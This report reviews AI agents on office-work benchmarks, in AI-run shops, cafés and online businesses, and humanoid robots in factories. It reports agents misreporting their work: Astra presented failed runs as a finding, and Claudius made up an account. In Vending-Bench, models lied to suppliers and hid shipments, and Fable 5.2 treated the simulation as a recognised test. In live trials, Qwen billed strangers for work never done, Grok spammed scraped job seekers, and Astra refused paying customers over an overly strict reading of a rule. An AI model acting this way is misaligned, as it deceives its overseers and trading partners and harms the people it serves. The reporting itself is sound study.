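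Fable 5 also came close in two other published examples, the apartment design and a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The floor plans were more accurate than those of earlier models, and the animation was smoother and matched the voiceover better, but the Center did not consider either project finished. An automation rate counts a near miss as zero, just like an empty file, so it can rise suddenly when models fix the last few faults in many projects at once. This may partly explain the jump to 41.3%, although the published figures don't show which additional projects Fable 5.2 completed.

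### Why the two tests disagree

Both tests evaluated GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same autumn, so a difference in models can't explain the gap. The tasks and the grading differ in several ways.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | One request, typically with one file to return | A whole commission, often with several files that must agree |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours (the 220 graded tasks) | 11.5 hours |
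| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, drawings, video, audio, web apps, reports |
| What graders decide | Which of the unlabelled pieces is better | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's |
| Best score in autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score reported in 2026 | About 74% | 41.3% |

GDPval's requests give the model the full context, which people at work often have to find out for themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues measured the effect of missing context by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

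The briefs in the Index also contain enough information to finish the job, so missing facts are not the main difficulty there. But the briefs mostly describe the result the client wants, so the agent has to plan the work and keep the files consistent.

The type of file matters because an agent has to be able to check its own work. It can check a report by reading it, but it has to watch an animation or play a game to check those. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures in architecture, games and web development to agents that could not verify their work and fix the mistakes. The reports and charts on which agents succeeded resemble GDPval tasks.

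GPT-5 had the same problem with the appearance of office documents. Over half of its PDFs for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted it to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, and the win rate rose by five percentage points, but 64% of its PowerPoint files still had glaring formatting errors, down from 86%.

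The two standards of acceptance also differ, but neither is always stricter. A GDPval deliverable can lose narrowly to excellent work and still be good enough to use. It can also beat mediocre work without being fit to send to a client, in which case it would fail the Index's standard.

The Index's evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the AI work was failing at the time. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex. At an automation rate of 41%, there should be many more borderline cases, so agreement on the newest models would be a better test of the method.

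Nobody appears to have graded the same deliverables by both standards, so how much each difference contributes is unknown. The difference in grading probably explains less of the original gap than the difference in work, because most of the common faults in the Index, such as missing parts and files that didn't open, would also have made a deliverable lose a GDPval comparison.

Both tests still leave out much of an office job. Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. But they argue that even high scores would not mean AI could take over a whole digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

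### The AI judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Index. This agent opens the AI's and the professional's files in suitable programs, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned the judge's threshold on four earlier systems until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%, then tried the judge on two newer models.

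The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge's acceptance rates were therefore too high by factors of 2.9 and 2.3, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order.

The Center's explanation is that judging a project requires the same skills as doing it. GPT-5.5's apartment design included an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface materials. To discover this, a judge has to open the model and look at its geometry, and agents are still weak at using 3D software. The tuning may also have contributed, because humans accepted only 3.3% of the deliverables from four systems across 240 projects. That is about 32 deliverables, which is not many for learning to tell good work from work that only looks good.

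This kind of error is hard to spot in the agreement rates developers usually report. GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts 66% of the time, only five points less than the experts agree with one another. That figure doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes are spread evenly or favour the newest and most polished models. If they favour the newest models, an AI judge will exaggerate progress even if it ranks every model correctly.

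### A second agent as critic

In the July tests, the Center also had a separate AI agent criticize the work before people judged it, because it had found that agents were too optimistic about their own output and rarely examined it critically. The critic acted as a demanding client, opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. The first agent revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out.

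The Center says this improves the results and lets extra spending produce better work, but it doesn't say by how much. The nearest measured figure is GPT-5's five-point gain on GDPval. That gain came from several changes made together, which also included making four attempts and having another copy of GPT-5 pick the best.

In Andy's machining test, by contrast, the models gained nothing from reviewing their own plans. This is probably because they only reread their text, whereas the critic could open the files and see faults that the first agent had missed. If so, a critic is most useful when the fault is visible in the result, such as a blank page or a truncated video. It might miss GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, because a critic that doesn't examine the 3D model will accept the picture too early, as the AI judge did.

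### Longer projects are not harder for AI

The Center grouped the Index's projects by how long they had taken the professional, to see whether AI succeeds less often on longer projects, as it does in software. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so the Center decided not to calculate a time horizon.

GDPval found the opposite, with win rates highest on tasks of up to two hours and falling steadily as tasks became longer. The two findings are compatible if length matters mainly among tasks of the same kind. Most GDPval tasks produce office documents, and a longer one usually has more requirements to meet. The Index mixes very different kinds of work. Transcribing a piece of music or trying out a real-time game can be quick for a professional but beyond the models. Models often finish digital art and programming tasks in minutes, though these can take a person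 hours.

Longer projects might therefore still be harder within a single category, such as architecture. The Index is too small to show whether they are. Even Fable 5, the best of the July models, had only about 38 successes, and dividing them by both category and length would leave almost none in each group. For a firm deciding what to delegate, the type of project is a better guide than the number of hours billed.

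### Multi-step work with company software

Newer benchmarks test agents on tasks that involve several programs or depend on an employer's own way of working. APEX-Agents, one of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, has agents use Google's office software for tasks of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. On the late-2026 leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points either way.

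Older APEX-Agents scores are hard to compare with these. In Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*, Opus 5 led with 43.5%. The later leaderboard gives the same model 65.8%, most likely because Mercor revised the test, which is now at version 1.1. The new leader is only about 10 points ahead of Opus 5 on the later leaderboard but 32 points ahead of Opus 5's older score, so comparing the leaders' scores across the two leaderboards would overstate how much AI has improved.

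Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from professional workflows in 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an average score of 77.4%, but it passed only 45.9% of the tasks. The other leading agents show a similar gap between score and pass rate. No company has a large lead on this kind of work. First and fifth place are just five tasks apart, and the agent in second place runs on Kimi 3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

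Epoch AI gave six models jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026 the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

One of Astra's mistakes shows why. While running a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it. Fable 5.1 made a more visible mistake by cramming so much into a chart that the message was lost, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style.

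Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work. It dropped this task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but the remaining score then understates what the models can do. Epoch soon repeated the test with newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard.

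The way a test is scored can change which model comes first. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 came out slightly ahead when the models' work was compared directly. Opus 5.5 also costs half as much per unit of text, and Anthropic recommends it for most office work, even though Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index.

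The choice of tasks matters even more. For GDPx, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to be worth the most, including finance, law, chip design and biology. The best model scored 12% in November 2026, far below the 75.5% on APEX-Agents. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how well AI does office work in general.

### Doing the same job every time

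A company does many office jobs again and again, such as a report at the end of each month. It needs an agent that succeeds every time, and an average score doesn't show whether it has one. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share *a* of all attempts across a set of tasks, and attempts each task *k* times. The share of tasks on which it succeeds every time must lie, on average, between

*a*ᵏ and *a*.

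The lower limit applies if the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task and each attempt is independent of the others. The upper limit applies if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. An agent that averages 75.5%, as Sonnet 5.5 does on APEX-Agents, would complete between 43% and 75.5% of tasks correctly three times in a row. For twelve times in a row, as with a year of monthly reports, the lower limit would fall to 3%. An agent near the upper limit is far more useful, because the firm can find out which jobs it handles well and give it only those.

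A small test on software tasks shows how to tell consistent failures from occasional ones. In September 2026, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Fable 5.1 attempted each task three times and succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs. It solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, so the remaining task accounts for three of the five failures. The other two failures were on one or two tasks, which means Fable 5.1 solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. With the same independent chance of success on every run, the expected number would be about 16.

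With so few tasks, the difference could be luck, but it fits the idea that failures cluster in particular jobs. GDPval would allow the same analysis, since each model did every task three times, but its main figure averages the attempts. Running a test repeatedly costs much less than having experts grade the results. Fable 5.1's 63 runs cost $75, while reviewing 63 office deliverables at GDPval's average pace would take an expert about 114 hours and cost about $5,400.

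## Businesses run by AI agents

Running a small shop consists mostly of office tasks that current models do well one at a time, such as writing to suppliers, comparing prices and answering customers. But a shopkeeper has to do them for months, and each decision limits the next, because money spent on the wrong stock in March isn't available in April. Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of an office fridge, a shop, a café and more than twenty online businesses. Nearly all of these businesses lost money, although similar agents make steady profits in a simulation.

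### Project Vend: an office fridge

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in the staff chat. It had a starting balance, a web search tool and a place to keep notes. Its emails all went to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent and charged an hourly fee to restock the fridge.

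Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful goods, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Tungsten cubes became a craze among the staff. Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

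Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. One of them questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. At the end of March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never found out what caused this.

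Claudius's poor performance was typical of Andon Labs' agents. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of them had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but they planned poorly and put pleasing customers ahead of profit.

### Phase two and its unclear cause

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, also titled *Project Vend*, reports that the shop improved and that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had customer-tracking software, an inventory list showing each item's cost, a web browser, reminders, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. A person still had to approve every purchase.

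Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash's decisions.

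Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Nobody can say which change made the shop profitable, because Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions, management, product range and number of locations over the same few months and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a rule that Claudius must research the price and delivery time before quoting them. This is plausible because the rule prevents the mistake behind the tungsten losses, but it is only an impression. The customers' behavior had also changed, as Anthropic's staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

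A trial with new customers suggests that an agent that makes money from polite colleagues can still be easy to exploit. Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal run a similar machine in their newsroom, with one agent as shopkeeper and another as chief executive. According to Futurism, the business started with $1,000 and was ruined by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters had worked systematically to get the stock for free.

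### Vending-Bench: a simulated year

A real shop can't be rerun with a different model, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or substitute goods, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

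A model's Vending-Bench score is its final bank balance, averaged over several runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. A simulated year cost $810 in fees for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting those fees and the initial $500 narrows Astra's lead, leaving it with about $14,200 in profit and Sol with about $13,800.

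Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach a balance of about $63,000, four times Astra's. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than measuring a person's score on the test, so the comparison is only rough.

Newer models are not always better at running a business. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. Its successor, Fable 5.2, has the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, but came 12th on Vending-Bench in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, says that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, such as that every product has a set price sensitivity. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It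 also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and negotiated poorly, although it isn't clear that this was because it suspected a test.

Some of the high scores come partly from dishonesty. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had paid the lower amounts. Sol kept goods it had never been charged for. Grok refused most refunds, and its notes to itself included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

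### Andon Market, San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in a wealthy part of San Francisco. It took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) describes the set-up as a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. People do the physical work, and Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Luna has access to the bank account, email, bookkeeping and security cameras. According to a post under its name, *On Running a Real Business*, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day and turns to a human board when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

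Early visitors to the shop found empty front windows, no sign, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report. In iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, a blogger saw few customers and two employees with nothing to do. Luna's plan had been for customers to ask for each price by telephone. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, citing an article in Der Spiegel, reports that the employees eventually ignored this and labelled the goods themselves.

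Luna also managed its staff poorly. It failed to schedule employees when the shop needed them and forgot its own policy on lateness. Schäfer criticises it for ignoring labour law and being far too generous. One employee, Felix Carson, said that a human manager would have obtained the permits for the awning and the sign long ago. He gave Luna credit for letting local artists and traders sell their work in the shop, on terms Luna negotiates itself.

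After about four months, the shop had sold 800 items for roughly $25,000, and just under $62,000 of the original money was left. The AI had cost about $26,000, or more than $32 per item sold, while the average item brought in $31. In September 2026, a reporter from the news site SFGate found no customers and nothing useful to buy, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

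The true loss was probably larger than the $38,000 that these accounts imply. The business started with $100,000, took in $25,000 and ended with $62,000, so it would have spent about $63,000. Rent and AI alone would come to $56,000, leaving only $7,000 for four months of stock, fittings and two people's wages. Andon Labs presumably paid some of these bills separately.

### The Stockholm café

In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that used Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Mona started competently, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which cites the Associated Press. The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries.

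The daily ordering went badly. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it missed the deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. To avoid having fresh tomatoes spoil, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

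By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, partly on setup. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. The café was still struggling in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

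### Online businesses with real money

In three trials in the second half of 2026, agents ran businesses without physical premises. The start-up Bottleneck Labs ran two of them, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* and *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), and gave each agent its own computer, email and real money. In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and run them with a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a browser.

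| Trial | Agents | Money and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, running an existing iPhone app | $350, 24 hours | Five more users, no new revenue, $447 lost |
| Bottleneck Labs, September 2026 | Seven models, told to make as much money as possible | $300 each, 72 hours | No revenue, about $3,200 lost, most of it on AI fees |
| Andon Labs, December 2026 | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, five businesses each | $1,000 per business, 77 hours | 12 sales worth $826, $2,742 lost before AI fees |

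In the September trial, Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and spammed them.

Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages in its own trial, so the agents had to find customers by advertising. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mainly energy-code reports for builders and funeral programmes printed the same day. It still lost $203 per business because it spent heavily on advertisements. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It spent little and sold nothing. It turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor, because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly.

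### Why simulated profits do not carry over

In Vending-Bench, customers turn up according to a formula, and the agent only has to stock what they want at a reasonable price. Finding customers was the hardest part of the real businesses. The simulation also has no wages or permits and almost no rent.

Simulation also makes the AI look cheap. For most of the agents with published costs, a simulated year costs at most a few hundred dollars in fees, whereas Luna ran up $26,000 in four months. Luna is instructed to work around the clock, and it has sub-agents, staff and cameras to deal with. Lying also has fewer consequences in a simulation that ends after a year. A real supplier who discovers hidden shipments can sue or stop delivering, and a real customer who is refused a refund can ask the bank for the money back.

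The models also ranked differently in the two tests. Fable 5.2 was 12th in the simulation but sold far more than its two rivals in December. Versions of Astra led both tests, but one did so by trading well and the other by hardly trading. Five businesses per model over three days are too few for a firm ranking, but a high score on Vending-Bench clearly doesn't show that an agent can find customers.

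### Which failures have faded

The agents' memory has improved the most. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so in a job that lasts for months the scaffold must drop or summarise old messages. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that Mona forgot what it had ordered once the order fell out of this window. Claudius's return to discounts and Luna's forgotten lateness policy look like the same problem. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* says that such breakdowns still occur but were worst before developers trained models on long contexts. The best agents on Vending-Bench now work as steadily at the end of the year as at the beginning, partly because they have better tools for notes and reminders.

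There is much less evidence of progress in physical common sense. The mistakes with the eggs and the canned tomatoes date from spring 2026, and nobody appears to have tested whether newer models would repeat them. Vending-Bench can't measure such progress, because its simulated goods never need cooking and never explode.

Agents in the simulation now yield to pressure less, and some have the opposite fault. Sonnet 3.7 gave away tungsten cubes in 2025, while the September 2026 agents refused refunds and deceived their suppliers. Some agents still yield, as Luna's generosity to its staff and Fable 5.2's weak haggling show. A fair test would be to let the Wall Street Journal's reporters try to pressure a late-2026 model.

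Agents have hardly improved at acting without being prompted. Between messages, an agent has to decide when to wake up and what to do next. Almost every agent in Bottleneck Labs' September trial chose to sleep for most of it, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. Luna still had no permit for its sign after months of trading. Astra's inaction in December is harder to judge. The trial ranked agents by profit over three days, and a new business with few customers loses the least money by spending nothing, so a person who wanted the prize might also have done nothing.

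### Would a human manager have done better?

None of the real businesses was compared with a similar one run by a human, so their losses alone don't show that the AI was to blame. Andon Market's rent for four months was $30,000, more than its total sales, so it would have lost money even if its stock and AI had been free. Andon Labs chose the premises, and many new shops lose money in their first months even under experienced owners. Ten purchases a day would not cover a barista's wages, whether a human or an AI ordered the supplies.

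But the agent influenced how many people came in, because a shop with empty windows, no sign and no visible prices will lose customers wherever it is. Other losses, such as the unusable eggs and the cubes sold below cost, came directly from the agents' decisions.

Novelty probably helped the café, so it is a weak excuse for the results. The café took about $200 a day in its first month, when newspapers were writing about it and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong trade. By November the visitors had gone. The season may have contributed, since outdoor seats are of little use in a Swedish winter.

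Small scale explains the AI bill better than it explains the weak sales. If the shop sold twenty times as much and Luna's costs stayed the same, the AI would cost about 5% of revenue instead of more than 100%. Cheaper models would also help: on Vending-Bench, GPT-6 Sol achieved 93% of Astra's score at an eighth of the price. The losses due to AI costs could disappear within a year or two, even if the agents' judgment doesn't improve.

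The December trial is the best evidence against blaming the location, because its businesses had no physical location. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, it would have made about 26 sales instead of 11. With the same average price and no extra costs, its five businesses would have lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013, not counting the cost of the AI. Weak selling therefore seems to explain most of the loss, although 11 sales is a small sample and the lack of reputation of a three-day-old website may also have reduced sales.

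Managers would be easier to compare fairly if they all ran the same business. Andon Labs has begun building "digital clones", which simulate a real business from its state on a given day. Different AI models, or a person, could then each run the café with the same starting debts and stock.

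## Robots and AI in working factories

Car plants should be the most likely place for adaptive robots to pay for themselves, because work arrives at a steady pace and the same parts come by hundreds of times a day. Carmakers and their suppliers have tried these robots on a few tasks, mostly carrying and sorting, but have published little about how fast the robots work or how often people have to help them.

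### Sheet metal at BMW

The factory trial with the most published detail took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, a humanoid made by the Californian company Figure, took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. In February 2026, BMW Group reported that the robot had worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, and supported production of more than 30,000 cars.

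Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the targets for the company's robot. In each cycle, the robot had to load three parts to within 5 mm and finish within 84 seconds. More than 99% of the cycles in a shift had to succeed, with no interventions. Figure does not say whether the robot met any of these targets.

At three parts per cycle, the published total of 90,000 parts equals 30,000 cycles, or about one per car. Over the published 1,250 hours, that is roughly one cycle every 150 seconds, or 56% of the target pace. The robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line, so it could still have met the 84-second limit when it had work. The hours also equal only 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, although BMW describes the trial as lasting ten months.

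At 240 cycles per shift, a 99% success rate allows two failures. To also meet the target of no interventions, the robot would have had to correct those failures itself.

The forearm broke down more often than any other part of the robot because Figure had to fit a lot of movement and electronics into a small, hot space. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03, and retired all its Figure 02 robots after 11 months at the plant.

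### Sorting, carrying and plans for thousands

Figure 03 has a harder job at Spartanburg. It takes unsorted parts from containers and puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, as Torka explained in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (June 2026). The parts may have shifted on the way, so the robot has to look before each grasp. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this work a first demonstration and gives no speed or error rate.

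The humanoid robot at BMW's Spartanburg plant runs for four to five hours on a charge, after which a second can take over, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. BMW would not say how many robots it hopes to use. In August 2026 the plant's head of logistics told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

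BMW planned to start a pilot at its Leipzig plant in summer 2026 with AEON, a wheeled humanoid made by Hexagon. The robot is meant to help assemble high-voltage batteries and make components. Arnaud Robert, president of Hexagon Robotics, said that one of the robot's tasks for BMW is to carry spoilers about a hundred feet from one line to another (Koetsier, 2026, *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*).

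Hexagon also has one of the largest announced deployment plans. Hexagon (2026) said in April that Schaeffler, a German maker of motion technology, would deploy at least 1,000 AEON robots over seven years. That is about 140 a year across all of Schaeffler's factories. The title of Koetsier's interview wrongly suggests that all 1,000 would be in one building.

The plan follows a 2025 pilot in which AEON loaded, unloaded and inspected parts at a station with several machines, according to Compare the Cloud's *Schaeffler to deploy 1,000 Hexagon humanoid robots across global factories by 2032*. Of these trials, this one comes closest to the machinist's handling of the brass rod, although someone else had presumably worked out how to hold the parts. Hexagon's *Towards factory deployment* (2026) reports that AEON was only just entering Schaeffler's training site in August 2026. Schaeffler has also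 signed a phased agreement with the London start-up Humanoid for more than 1,000 robots, according to Abdullahi's *Schaeffler Eyes 1,000+ Humanoid Robots Across Global Factories by 2032* (2026). With two suppliers, Schaeffler can drop one if its robots perform poorly.

Other companies are at a similar or earlier stage. Mercedes is testing robots from the American firm Apptronik for sorting and handling components, and Hyundai plans to use robots to organise parts for its assembly workers. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 Apptronik robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in California in October 2026. Elon Musk said that shipments to customers could begin in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*,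 2026).

### Chinese factories and the Liuzhou training centre

In China in the spring of 2025, manufacturers and investors told Reuters that better AI would soon turn humanoid robots from spectacles into productive factory workers (Gulf Today, 2025). UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, had robots training at the carmakers Geely and BYD and the electronics maker Foxconn, and claimed more than 500 potential orders, according to China Daily's *Humanoids in factories share knowledge as they learn*.

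In August 2026 Reuters published an investigation, available on SigmaLive as *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*. Chen, Baptista and Park interviewed 40 people, reviewed nearly 1,000 government purchases, and found that humanoid robots were still too slow and error-prone for most industrial work. Geely's Zeekr brand had tested UBTech humanoids on sorting materials, moving boxes and handling components, but Geely told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles "handle all key tasks on the active assembly line". The electric-car maker Xiaomi, which says it has automated 91% of its assembly process, was still training humanoids for tasks such as installing nuts.

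Executives and researchers told Reuters that the robots struggle when the work departs from a programmed routine. A robot may do a task correctly at the workstation where it trained, then fail when the lighting, the angle or the object changes. Soft materials are especially difficult. To separate two pieces of fabric, a robot has to grip hard enough to hold the cloth without pulling it out of shape (People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026)).

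In April 2026 Reuters visited a UBTech-run centre in Liuzhou where companies hope to solve this with more training data. The centre has more than 100 humanoids, and about a dozen trainers use headsets and controllers to steer some of them through tasks such as sorting crates and packing noodles. A novice trainer might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced one might get one in 50.

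These numbers show how hard it is to produce good examples with these bodies and controllers, and how much depends on the trainer's skill. They do not measure the robots' AI, because a person was controlling every movement. The analyst Poe Zhao, citing industry estimates, told Reuters that the sector has about 500,000 hours of high-quality data and needs 100 million. A centre with a dozen trainers, each working 2,000 hours a year, could record at most 24,000 hours a year, even if every minute were usable. Closing the gap in one year would take more than 4,000 such centres. The 100 million figure is uncertain, and videos of people or better training methods could reduce the need for remote control.

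A member of staff at the centre said that the robots do simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed or output, but might catch up in two to three years. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. He sells the robots and has no obvious reason to understate their efficiency, so half is probably a generous estimate for typical factory work at the time.

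Both statements may already be out of date, because robots are getting better at working in unfamiliar settings, at least in companies' own tests. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test in 30 homes that were new to the robots. The robotics company Figure reported in September 2026 that its robots completed 56% of the household task trials there. No similar result is available for unfamiliar factory workstations.

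Sales have grown much faster than the evidence of useful work. UBTech shipped 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, twice the potential orders it had claimed that spring. But governments bought many of the robots sold in China. Public bodies there spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. According to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, and most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues.

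Factory capacity is an even weaker sign of demand. In September 2026, UBTech opened a plant in Liuzhou where it aims to build more than 10,000 robots a year (Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026)). Of the first 30 robots trained at a school in Hangzhou, only four had been put to work after more than two months. One of the four inspects a Nestlé workshop and another plays the piano (Guangming Online's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026)).

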